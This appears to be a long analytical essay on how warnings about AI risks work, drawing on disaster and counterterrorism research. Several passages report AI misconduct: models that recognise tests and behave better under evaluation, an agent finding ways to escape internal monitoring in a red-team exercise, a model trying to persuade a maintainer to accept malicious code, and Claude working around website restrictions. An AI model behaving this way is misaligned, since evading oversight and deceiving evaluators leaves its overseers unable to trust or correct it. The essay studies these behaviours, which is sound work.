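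The turtle's advice takes seconds to understand and almost no effort to follow, which may be why perceived threat mattered so little. A person doesn't need to be very frightened to close a window, but leaving home for a week may take more fear. Most residents of a petrochemical town may also agree that a release would be dangerous, and a belief that nearly everyone shares can't explain why only some intend to shelter. The surveys measured intentions, not what people did in a release, and the result may apply mainly to the most recent survey. Still, they suggest that people living beside a hazardous industry can learn a response without being persuaded to feel more afraid, whereas warnings about AI have so far put far more effort into raising fear than into teaching a response.

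On 3 February 2023 a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, and 11 of the derailed cars carried hazardous material. Three days later, the agencies in charge burned off the remaining vinyl chloride because they feared an explosion. The burn spread soot and fumes over the surrounding area, but nobody gave residents clear instructions. They received little advice about their wells or the air in their homes, and some of it was contradictory.

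For *What drives household protective actions in an industrial crisis*, Toland, Whelton and colleagues surveyed 259 people in the region about six months later and used 181 responses in their statistical models. Half of respondents had asked for tests of their air, water or soil. About 15% had moved away or were trying to, and 65% had changed the filter in their heating or cooling system.

Environmental cues had a limited role. Soot in the home was only weakly related to requesting tests and changing filters, and a new smell, which 61% had noticed, did not appear in the final models. People who thought the response had been unfair or lacked transparency were more likely to request tests, and to change filters or use air purifiers. Those who thought officials had communicated badly were more likely to relocate. Based on the PADM's account of trust, someone might expect people with low opinions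 of the response to take less protective action. Respondents' trust in agencies, media and community groups did not predict any of the three actions once the models took other factors into account.

These results need some caution. Only 62% of people who requested tests got them, so some may have come to think the response was unfair because they didn't get the test they asked for. Opinions about fairness and about communication were strongly correlated, and a survey of 181 people can't separate them well. Toland and colleagues also started with 23 possible predictors and removed the weak ones step by step, which tends to make the remaining ones look stronger than they are. The people who responded may also have been the angriest or the worst affected.

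People who distrust a company may still do a great deal, but choose the actions themselves. In East Palestine, 64% of respondents who had received no warning or guidance took at least one of the three actions. After an AI incident, people who suspect that a developer is hiding something might cancel accounts, withdraw cash or unplug equipment, whether or not this helps.

### Do people trust AI companies?

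Americans have little confidence in either AI companies or their regulators. The Next Web (2026) reported that in a February 2026 survey, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly, and 67% had little or none in the government to regulate it effectively. Democrats are now more skeptical of the government than Republicans are, which is a shift from before (Pew Research Center, 2026). Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still above 2023 and 2024 levels.

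Opinions of AI companies vary by company and by party. Axios (2026) reported on an annual poll of corporate reputations in which OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, compared with a gap of one point in 2024. Anthropic, which often says its own industry is dangerous, ranked 15th of 100 companies. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found distrust of AI almost entirely in rich English-speaking countries, so American polls are a poor guide to how people in Brazil or Japan would respond to a company's warning.

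None of these polls measured whether people believe the companies' warnings. Someone can think a company is reckless and still believe its warning that its product is dangerous. The recklessness might even make the danger more believable. The Pew figures suggest that having the government issue the warnings instead would not solve the problem, at least in the United States.

Trust in AI companies can also weaken support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that Americans who trusted companies to develop AI safely were less supportive of slowing AI down or banning some kinds of it, while those who trusted the government to regulate AI were more supportive. This is likely because people who trust companies expect them to deal with the problem themselves. A company that warns frankly about a danger may earn this kind of trust, so its warning could lead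 some people to worry less.

An experiment could test the effect of the source by giving everyone the same AI warning and varying whether it came from a company, an academic or an official. The nearest results are only loosely relevant. In an online experiment about AI's effects on the environment, it made little difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist, but neither stood to gain from it. *When Do Sources Persuade* describes an experiment that changed how credible people thought a hypothetical source was. The change lasted, but it did not affect how persuasive they found opinion articles on a fairly nonpartisan issue. On more partisan issues, credibility made some difference. If AI becomes more partisan, as the reputation poll suggests it might, the source of a warning could start to matter more.

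### Are the warnings marketing?

In October 2026, Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing for the aftermath of a major AI disaster (summarised in The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic prepare for public backlash after catastrophic AI event*, 2026). Executives expected a large cyberattack that could cut off banking, power, water or the internet, and many thought a serious incident was inevitable within six to 12 months. The companies were also educating members of Congress so they could influence whatever laws followed. OpenAI confirmed that it ran such exercises but said the scenarios were "not treated as inevitable".

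In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) calls this an old script. American cybersecurity experts have been imagining digital catastrophes since the 1990s. In 1996, the research organisation RAND published an exercise in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Thirty years later the United States is at war with Iran, and Lawson says cyberattacks have been the least effective of Iran's responses. In the script, disaster is inevitable, the public will panic, and only a disaster, or the fear of one, will get Washington to act. Journalists then treat the fact that serious people are worried as evidence that the threat is real.

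Lawson thinks these exercises can work as sophisticated marketing, in which the company tells a particular audience, here Congress, the story it wants that audience to hear. He grants that disaster planning is important and that some exercises are rigorous. But he argues that appeals to fear often backfire, and that they usually promote a policy that benefits whoever makes the appeal.

He is right that a scenario isn't evidence. Imagining an attack on the water supply in detail doesn't make it more likely. He is also right to be suspicious of who is involved when Congress writes emergency laws. A company that has already explained the problem to a senator's staff is well placed to suggest a solution it can afford.

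But the history of failed predictions is weaker evidence than it looks, because AI systems have already broken into real computers. OpenAI's models did so at Hugging Face in July, three months before the story about the exercises. A company can also benefit from a claim that is true, just as an umbrella seller benefits from a correct forecast of rain. The company's motive is a good reason to check the claim with someone else.

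The companies have also said things that are hard to explain as marketing. Anthropic disclosed Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police while it was trying to win over investors before a share sale. It could have chosen a more flattering story if it had only wanted to look powerful. In September 2026, subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over their leaders' public support for slowing AI development, which the lawsuit describes as an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The executives' statements have already cost the companies legal fees.

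Even these examples have other explanations. A company may disclose an incident because the police or a journalist would have found out anyway, or because a reputation for honesty helps it sell to banks and hospitals. Executives may not have expected the lawsuit when they spoke. Harm to a company is good evidence that its warning was sincere only if the company foresaw the harm and could have avoided it by keeping quiet.

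It therefore makes sense to judge each warning separately. A company that says its newest model is too dangerous to release is also advertising the model, so people should discount the statement heavily unless it comes with test results. A company has much less to gain from saying that it failed to notice for two months what one of its older models had done. A call for regulation falls in between, depending on whether the company supports a specific law that would restrict its own work or only the general idea of rules. The executives who expect a major incident within a year have made a prediction that anyone can check in October 2027.

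### Companies that warn and keep building

People also treat a company's actions as a social cue. If an AI company warns of catastrophe while training a bigger model, most people will conclude that it isn't really worried, just as they would about a neighbour who says a flood is coming and then goes back to laying a new carpet.

AI companies reply that if one of them stopped, less careful rivals would carry on, and the world would be no safer. This argument is convenient for the companies but coherent, and it means that continuing to build is only weak evidence that they don't believe their own warnings. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a company that believed its warnings would keep building 80% of the time because of its rivals, and one that didn't would do so 99% of the time. Someone who initially put the chance that the company was sincere at 50% should lower it only to 45% after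 seeing it keep building. If it paused, they should raise it to 95%, because an insincere company would almost never pause. Whatever the exact numbers, a pause should be much more informative than business as usual whenever it is rare and expensive.

OpenAI has paused some of its training twice. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

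Idle computers are expensive, so the pauses probably reflected real concern. They may also have been partly for show, since OpenAI had lawmakers and investors to reassure. The concern was about particular problems at OpenAI. An 11-day pause to fix a containment failure is some evidence that the company took the failure seriously, but much weaker evidence about whether it thinks AI could cause a catastrophe in ten years.

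One weakness of the pauses as social cues was that the public could learn of them only from the company. People who distrust its warnings can also distrust its account of the pause. If rivals keep training, the cue is also mixed, as when one household evacuates and its neighbors stay.

The pauses may have had more influence on what people think is possible. Some people believe that AI is dangerous but that nobody can do anything about it. OpenAI, a leading company, stopped its most important work for 11 days and survived, which is modest evidence that longer pauses are feasible. Whether competitors would join them is still unknown.

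### Outside evaluators and auditors

If a company's warning isn't convincing enough on its own, someone without the same interests could check it. In the earlier example, a warning from a company that gains from warnings raised the listener's belief from 10% to 14%. If a disinterested evaluator examines the evidence separately and agrees, the belief should rise to 60%. If another company with the same incentives agrees instead, it should rise only to 20%. If the evaluator merely repeats the company's report, the belief should stay at 14%, however prestigious the evaluator is.

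Evaluators need to see the evidence first-hand, and several arrangements now allow this. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The four groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

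Outsiders with this kind of access have published unwelcome findings. For METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), two researchers spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored the AI agents it used internally. They found several ways for an agent to escape monitoring, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. An evaluator that depends on a company for access has a reason to avoid criticising it, so a critical report is more believable than a favourable one.

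The evaluators are not entirely neutral, though, because many of their staff went into this work out of worry about AI. A sceptic could accept that METR has no financial reason to exaggerate and still suspect it of what Wood calls a knowledge bias. Confirmation from someone who had expected to find no danger might persuade such a sceptic more, so it could be worth giving a few qualified doubters the same access as the evaluators.

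Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline is part of the White House's plan to carry out its Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before those standards are settled.

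The companies will choose their own auditors, which is a familiar weakness of auditing. A more basic limitation is that an audit of internal controls doesn't check whether a particular warning is true. An auditor might establish that a company tests its models properly and reports incidents on time, which would make the company more trustworthy in general and its next warning a little more believable. But a hospital still wouldn't know whether an AI-run attack is likely this winter. To know that, it needs someone to confirm the particular warning, as Britain's cybersecurity agency did for the encryption discoveries in December, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

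Confirmation also has to come from people the audience trusts, in words it understands. In East Palestine, the US Environmental Protection Agency and Norfolk Southern's contractors did much of the testing. Of the residents who got results, 73% found them hard to understand and 75% doubted their accuracy. Three-quarters of respondents had little or no trust in information from the railway and its contractors. Respondents most trusted their own doctors, community groups and academic researchers. A technical report by METR may be enough for a regulator, but a small clinic is more likely to listen to its IT supplier. Evaluators might reach more people by briefing these suppliers than by publishing another report.

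Speed is also a problem. Evaluators already working inside a company could in principle confirm an emergency within hours, because they know its systems and don't have to wait for access. But an agreement that lets the company ask for redactions and delays is designed for reports that take weeks. If an AI-run attack is spreading, a hospital needs the evaluators' opinion before it decides whether to disconnect. The companies and evaluators would have to agree beforehand on who may speak publicly in an emergency and whether they need permission.

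## A hazard that can react to the warning

Terrorist groups and capable AI systems are strategic hazards, meaning sources of harm that can observe defences or warnings and change their behaviour in response. Either might react to a warning by switching to a less protected target. A hurricane's path, by contrast, does not depend on the forecast. Telling Miami to evacuate won't make the storm turn towards Tampa, where more people are at home.

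An AI system could react to a warning by changing when or where it does harm, by hiding the early signs the warning would depend on, or by influencing what people believe about the warning. People who misuse AI could do all of this too, and evidence about them is easy to mistake for evidence about AI systems. If someone uses AI to fake an emergency broadcast, we learn what that person wanted, but very little about what the system would do on its own.

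Most warning research concerns hazards that can't react to a warning. Studies of terrorism provide the closest evidence on hazards that can react, and much of that evidence consists of mathematical models.

### Spending against storms and against enemies

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, worked out how to divide a limited budget between sites that need protection. The best plan is to concentrate the money where it does the most good if the threat is a matter of chance, but to spread it to limit the damage at the most vulnerable site if the threat is an enemy.

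Suppose two hospitals would each suffer 100 units of damage in a disaster. Each unit of spending reduces the damage by 8 at hospital A, which is easy to reinforce, and by 4 at hospital B. The government has nine units to spend. The table compares a storm, which is equally likely to hit either hospital, with an attacker, who sees the spending and picks the weaker one.

| Plan | Expected damage from the storm | Damage from the attacker |
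| --- | --- | --- |
| All nine units on hospital A | 64 | 100 |
| Three units on A and six on B | 76 | 76 |

Spending everything on hospital A is the better plan against the storm, but it achieves nothing against the attacker, because the attacker goes to hospital B and does as much damage as if the government had spent nothing.

An attacker can also respond by trying harder. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) models an attacker who sees the defences and then decides how much effort to make. In one example, the probability of damage is a ÷ (10 × (a + d + c)), where a is the attacker's effort, d is the defender's spending and c is the target's built-in security. The attacker chooses the effort that maximises expected gain minus effort. If success is worth 160 units to the attacker and c is 1, the best effort is 4√(d + 1) − (d + 1), or zero if that is negative.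 The last column of the table shows what the same spending would achieve against a hazard whose strength stayed fixed at 3.

| Defender's spending | Attacker's best effort | Probability of damage | Probability if effort stayed at 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 4 | 5.0% | 4.3% |
| 8 | 3 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 15 | 0 | 0% | 1.6% |

A modest defence makes this attacker try harder, which cancels part of the benefit, but a strong one deters the attack. Money spent on a strong defence therefore buys more protection than it would against a storm, because a storm can't be deterred.

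Zhuang and Bier also prove that, in their model, a defender generally does at least as well by letting the attacker see the defences as by keeping them secret. The defender could always announce what they would have done in secret, and the attacker would respond in the same way, so being open only adds options. But the proof assumes that both sides know each other's aims and abilities, so the attacker can already work out what the defender would do in secret and learns nothing from an announcement.

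Real attackers often can't work out which locations are defended, or how. Richter (2025) reports on research by Kyle Hunt of the University at Buffalo, which found that agencies may help attackers do so by announcing new security technology. The assumption that defenders know an attacker's aims is even less realistic for an AI system acting outside human control, because its developers may not know what it is trying to do.

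### When a warning makes the attacker wait

Attackers can learn from a public warning that someone has noticed them. Bakshi and Pinker (2018), in *Public Warnings in Counterterrorism Operations*, modelled a government that warns about terrorism repeatedly. Each warning makes the public more alert, so the terrorists may postpone their attack. People then take the warning for a false alarm, and it can lose credibility because it delayed the attack.

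Suppose a resident thinks there is an 80% chance that the government's terrorism warnings are good, meaning that an attack would follow 70% of them, and a 20% chance that they are poor, meaning that an attack would follow only 10%. After three warnings and no attack, the resident's confidence that the warnings are good should fall to 13%. This reasoning would be sensible for hurricanes, which don't react to warnings. But if the terrorists called off three real attacks because of the warnings, the resident has stopped trusting a source that was right each time.

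In Bakshi and Pinker's model, the prospect of such false alarms leads either to long periods of continuous warning or to more attacks while the warning level is low. They recommend that governments decide separately whether to warn the public and whether to deploy security forces. A city could then put more guards at its stations without announcing an alert, and save the alert for when it wants the public to do something.

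An attacker might also delay on purpose to discredit the person giving the warning. In *Crying about a strategic wolf*, Kolb and Conitzer (2020) analysed an expert who sees uncertain signs that an attack is possible and wants people to believe both this warning and later ones. They found that an adversary who delays increases warning fatigue, but that the prospect of delay also makes the expert less tempted to exaggerate, since exaggerating would add to the false alarms.

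These results are about idealised terrorists, but there is some evidence that real ones react to what governments say in public. IGCC's *Terrorists answer verbal attacks with violence*, a summary from a University of California research institute, describes a study of governments' threats and denunciations against the Islamic State group. The study found that the group typically attacked civilians within two days of such a statement, and that every three statements led to about one additional attack, with an average of more than six deaths. Governments may speak out when violence is already rising, so the statements may not have caused all of the additional attacks. The statements were also not warnings to the public, and a public warning, such as telling commuters to watch for unattended bags, may not provoke anyone.

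### Could an AI system wait or go elsewhere?

Criminals who use AI can read warnings too. If an alert names a flaw in a widely used program, they can exploit it until the program's users repair it. This is a good reason for Anthropic and OpenAI not to have named the affected algorithms in their encryption statement of December 2026, but without the names, network operators couldn't tell which of their systems were exposed. Weather forecasters don't face this choice, because naming the streets at risk doesn't change a tornado's path.

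A delay can be valuable even if it makes the warning look mistaken. If hospitals need three weeks to repair a flaw and the warning makes a criminal gang wait four, the patients are safe. The gang may then attack someone else, so the warning may protect the hospitals without making the country safer.

There is much less evidence about AI systems acting by themselves. When Claude worked around restrictions on real websites, it was adapting to an obstacle in its task, and there was no public warning for it to react to. It seems reasonable to infer that an AI agent told to break into hospitals would move on to another when the first one disconnected, because its task would require it.

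An AI system might read a warning about itself and wait until people lost interest, but this is speculation. The system would need a goal that lasted for weeks, knowledge of the warning and some way to act later. No public incident seems to have combined all three.

Even simple reactions could be a problem if they are fast. The Islamic State group typically took up to two days to respond to a denunciation. An AI agent that found one route closed could try another in seconds, while people were still checking whether the alert was real, so the alert might be out of date by the time they acted on it.

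### Tests that a system can recognise

Long-run warnings about AI often depend on tests of whether a model can or will do something dangerous. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an international scientific review, reports that some models can distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Such a model may therefore appear less dangerous when tested, whereas radiation does not fall when someone switches on a meter.

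Suppose that 10% of new systems are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of dangerous systems and never flags a safe one. Out of 1,000 systems, 100 are dangerous, and 20 of those pass the test along with all 900 safe ones. The probability that a system that passes is dangerous is therefore 20 ÷ 920, or 2.2%.

Now suppose dangerous systems recognise half the tests and behave well in them. The test catches only 40% of the dangerous systems, and the other 60 pass along with the 900 safe ones. A clean result then lowers the probability that a system is dangerous from 10% to only 6.3%.

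The difference could change a decision. Under the cost-loss rule, an official who believed the 2.2% figure would skip a precaution that costs 4% of the loss it would prevent, but an official who knew about the missed tests would take it.

Repeating the test might help a lot or hardly at all. If every dangerous system recognises a random half of the tests, a second clean result lowers the probability that the system is dangerous to 3.8%, and ten clean results lower it to less than 0.1%. If instead half of the dangerous systems recognise every test of this type and the other half recognise none, a single clean result again gives 6.3%, but a second lowers it only to 5.5%. Further tests of this type can't lower it below about 5.3%. An evaluator who sees only clean results can't tell which situation applies, so a different kind of test may be more informative than ten more of the same kind.

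In this example, a safe system never fails the test, so a failure is as convincing as ever. Test recognition would then lead to too few warnings, but it would not make the warnings that evaluators do issue less reliable. Real tests can also lead to false alarms, because a model that takes a scenario for fiction may behave worse in it than it would in real life.

A system can also behave differently in a test without trying to deceive anyone. In 2015, US regulators accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. The cars did this without any motive of their own, though the company had one. A model may similarly have learned during training to be more careful in situations that resemble a test. Researchers have observed that behaviour can change in tests, so a clean result is weaker evidence than it looks, whatever the cause of the change.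 It remains speculation that a system might hide a dangerous ability for months to prevent a warning.

### How persuasive is AI?

Even a correct warning fails if people don't believe it, and AI is good at changing what people believe. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people argue for British policy positions in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

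Elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, moved participants by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated. AI models moved participants 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In another experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate some of it to Save the Children. Talking with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking with a professional canvasser.

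AI's advantage seems to come mainly from quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters, and a typical conversation with it contained about 37 checkable claims. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against AI. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

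The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that the effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect from the conversations with people.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. Some used one that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of those then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

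The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the threat that AI persuasion poses to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not appeared in the real world, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency could use it.

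### Checking a warning with a chatbot

People who use a chatbot to check a warning bring up the subject themselves, want an answer and will probably read it. The 21-point conversation is therefore a closer comparison than the eight weeks of covert persuasion. It is still imperfect, because researchers had set that chatbot up to change people's minds, and most chatbots have no such instructions. People under stress in an emergency may also read only the first few words of a reply, and AI lost its advantage over debaters when its replies were short.

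The effect fades over months, which is reassuring for long-run warnings because people have time to hear other views. It is little comfort in an emergency, when a family deciding whether to leave home could make the wrong choice after being misled for only an hour.

Chatbots have already given people wrong answers about a real warning. The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025) reported that as a tsunami threatened the Pacific coasts in July 2025, the chatbot Grok repeatedly told users that Hawaii's warning had been cancelled when it had not. Users reported similar problems with the AI summaries in Google Search. After that month's floods in Texas, the Arizona Daily Star noted that chatbots differed on whether government staffing cuts had contributed to the deaths. These seem to have been ordinary mistakes. A chatbot can wrongly tell someone to stay on a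 beach even if nobody has tampered with it and it has no aims of its own.

An AI model's unintentional error could influence people about as much as deliberate persuasion. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports experiments in which people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI model. When the model had no instruction to persuade and provided relevant facts and counterarguments, belief fell by about 12 points. The researchers could not detect a difference between this effect and that of a model they had told to persuade. The effect was much weaker only when they told the model to avoid evidence and reasoned argument. If people respond mainly to what sounds like evidence, a chatbot that confidently gives false facts about an evacuation may convince them even if nobody intends it to.

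People also challenge a chatbot less than they would a neighbour. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to a person and others to an AI, though an AI wrote all the replies. Those who thought it was an AI argued less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine. Milling may therefore work less well with a chatbot, because people are less likely to raise the objection that would expose a mistake.

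Deliberate misuse is a separate danger. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and participants trusted AI more after the conversations that promoted the theory. Someone who wonders whether an emergency alert is a hoax is in much the same position. However, a later correction reversed the false beliefs, and telling the models to be accurate made them far less effective at spreading such beliefs. One model, GPT-5.2, nearly always refused to promote a conspiracy.

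People misusing AI can also fake the warning itself, or the evidence for it. According to *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025), social media filled with AI-made satellite images, invented footage of strikes and a fake recording of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert during the May 2025 standoff between India and Pakistan. A few such fakes could make people doubt the next real alert.

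An AI system has also tried to influence a real person without anyone asking it to. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which a model tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Zhang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that the maintainer refused and that the testers had turned off some of the usual safeguards. A system that tries to persuade someone in order to finish a task might also try to persuade people to dismiss a warning that got in its way, though this is an inference from a single type of incident. Organising a public campaign against a warning about itself would be quite different, and the idea that a system might do so is speculation for now.

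A more ordinary conflict of interest arises if the company that runs the chatbot also built the system that the warning is about. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could influence public debates by choosing which positions their models argue for. A developer could also have its chatbot play down an incident, and training it to be cautious about unconfirmed reports could have much the same effect. People who suspect such influence may ignore the chatbot even when it is right.

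Telling people that a chatbot may try to persuade them could offer some protection, but the evidence is mixed. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive on British policy questions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short general warning before the conversation also helped. But in the conspiracy experiments in *Just the Facts*, disclosing the AI's persuasive intent made no detectable difference. Perhaps people discount a policy argument once they know its purpose but still treat a factual claim as information. If so, disclosure would help least with factual questions, such as whether an alert is real.

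### When the government and an AI disagree

Official warnings will sometimes conflict with those from AI systems. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments with 599 residents of China. People trusted government warnings more than AI warnings, and their trust and willingness to protect themselves rose when the two agreed. When the warnings conflicted, people tended to follow the one with the higher alert level, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it.

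Fear of regret favours caution, so this is fairly reassuring if a chatbot wrongly plays down a danger, but less so if it exaggerates one. If officials tell a town it is safe and a chatbot tells residents to leave, some may well leave, as people did around Three Mile Island.

Agreement between sources may also strengthen a warning less than people expect. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mismatch between warning information and protective behavior*, surveyed 619 people in China and found that warnings from experts, from AI and from both together all affected how people prepared for disasters. The phrase "experts + AI < 2" in the paper's subtitle implies that combining the two achieved less than the sum of their separate effects. One possible reason is that people assume the AI and the experts use the same data.

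Both studies used natural or general disaster warnings, measured responses in a survey, and took place in a single country. Americans, who have little confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI, might give an official warning less of an initial advantage. The AI in these experiments was only a source of warnings, and little is known about how people would weigh a chatbot's answer if the emergency itself involved AI. Some would probably refuse to ask one, while others would ask out of habit.

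### The air-raid comparison

One fair objection is that warnings have long worked against enemies who can think. In the Second World War, air-raid sirens sent people in British cities to shelters, even though German commanders knew about the sirens and could choose different targets. Both sides adapted, but people didn't generally conclude that warnings were pointless.

A warning can still be useful when an opponent hears it, provided people can protect themselves in a way that works even if the opponent knows about it. A cellar protects people from bombs even if the pilot knows they are in it. Being able to treat patients with its network disconnected gives a hospital the same kind of protection. If the hospital instead relies on recognising an attacker's usual methods, the attacker can read the warning and change them.

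Sirens also had a drawback that would count as strategic in the bombing models, because a few aircraft could stop work across a whole district. In 1940, British factories began posting spotters on their roofs so that people could keep working after the siren until the planes were close. This added an environmental cue to a warning that had become too frequent to obey every time, and it worked because the spotters could see the planes.

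Several of the conditions that made this possible may be missing with AI. A bomber crew a few minutes from London could do little in response to a siren, but an AI agent might change its approach before people had finished reading the alert. An AI system might also appear harmless whenever people were observing it, a problem radar operators didn't have with bombers. People in the shelters could hear the engines and the guns, and everyone agreed that the bombers were hostile. They also didn't have to rely on the attackers to confirm a raid, whereas someone who checks an AI warning with a chatbot may be asking the system that the warning is about.

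## What an AI warning can tell people to do

Air-raid sirens were useful because people had shelters and believed they worked. An AI warning is harder to write, because it isn't always clear what people could do that would help. Research on hurricanes suggests that having a useful action to take matters more than how frightening the warning sounds.

### Believing that the action will work

*What predicts hurricane evacuation decisions?* analysed people's answers to questions about a hypothetical hurricane. Two beliefs best predicted their intention to evacuate: that leaving would reduce the harm to them (response efficacy), and that they could get hurt if they stayed at home. These beliefs explained much more of the variation in intentions than worry, fear, or views of the wind, storm surge and rain did. Someone who expects a severe storm may still plan to stay because they think their house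 will withstand it.

The survey measured beliefs and intentions at the same time, so the beliefs people reported may partly reflect what they already intended to do. For example, a person who has already decided to stay at home has a reason to tell a researcher that leaving wouldn't help much.

An experiment is better evidence of what a message can change. For *Is storm surge scary?*, Morss, Cuite and colleagues (2018) surveyed 1,716 residents of US coastal areas that Hurricane Sandy had affected in 2012. Each read about an imaginary hurricane due to make landfall in two days. The researchers randomly varied the description of the hazard (four versions), the description of its impact (two versions) and whether the message used frightening language. High-impact and frightening messages slightly raised people's intention to evacuate, their perception of the risk and their belief that evacuating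 would work. Mentioning storm surge made no difference to intentions or perceived risk. The strongest predictor was having evacuated for Sandy.

Every version of the message ended by explaining that evacuation was effective and how to do it, so the experiment shows how little fear adds to a message that already contains good advice. It couldn't measure the effect of the advice itself, because every participant received it.

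Studies of other hazards also support giving people advice rather than alarming them. *Unpacking Protection Motivation Theory* cites flood research in which people's precautions correlated more strongly with their beliefs about those precautions, such as whether they work and what they cost, than with their beliefs about the threat. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, three meta-analyses in health research support telling people how to deal with a threat.

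Some psychologists predict that people who are frightened by a warning but see nothing useful to do will reject it to protect themselves from the fear. *Age Group Differences in Household Accident Risk Perceptions* notes that this prediction has lacked empirical support. It also cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which raising people's perception of a risk had small effects on their behaviour, and larger effects when their confidence in the response to it also rose. An AI warning without advice will probably achieve little, but there is less reason to think it will backfire.

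The equivalent belief for AI depends on who receives the warning. A hospital administrator has to believe that disconnecting the network would keep an attack out. A minister has to believe that a new rule would make AI safer even if other countries don't adopt it. If a family hears that an AI system is outside human control, it is hard to name any action they could believe would help.

The belief that disconnecting works also has to be true, and during an emergency it may not stay true for long. Suppose an AI-run attack has reached ten of a region's 100 hospitals when officials send an alert, and the number doubles every half hour. Disconnecting protects only the hospitals that the attack has not yet reached. If they all disconnect immediately, they save 90. After half an hour of checking they save 80, after an hour 60, and after an hour and a half only 20. If an administrator takes 90 minutes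 to become convinced that disconnecting works, it may be too late to protect the hospital.

### Filling in the five contents

Mileti and Peek say every warning should cover the hazard, location, time, guidance and source. All five are harder to describe for AI than for a flood, for different reasons, and only some of the difficulties are the writer's fault.

A warning can describe a hazard only if someone knows how it works. That is possible for many cyberattacks, even when investigators don't know who or what is behind them. Telling a hospital that an attack spreads between connected computers explains why it should disconnect, just as telling drivers about a cloud of radioactive material explains why they should close their car windows. Whether a person or an AI system is directing the attack can wait for a later message, unless the advice depends on it. A system outside human control is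 much harder to describe, because nobody knows how it would cause harm. Better drafting can't fix this, since a vivid description would be a guess and people would prepare for the harm it described.

A hazard that spreads through software usually has no meaningful location, but a warning can list the exposed systems instead. Mileti and Peek recommend marking a danger zone by landmarks that residents recognise, such as highways and rivers. The equivalent for software is the name users see on the screen, rather than the name of a component that only programmers know. Even a warning that uses familiar names can fail, because many organisations have no complete list of the software they use. A clinic, for example, may not know that its appointment system contains the faulty component, and it would have to find that out before the emergency.

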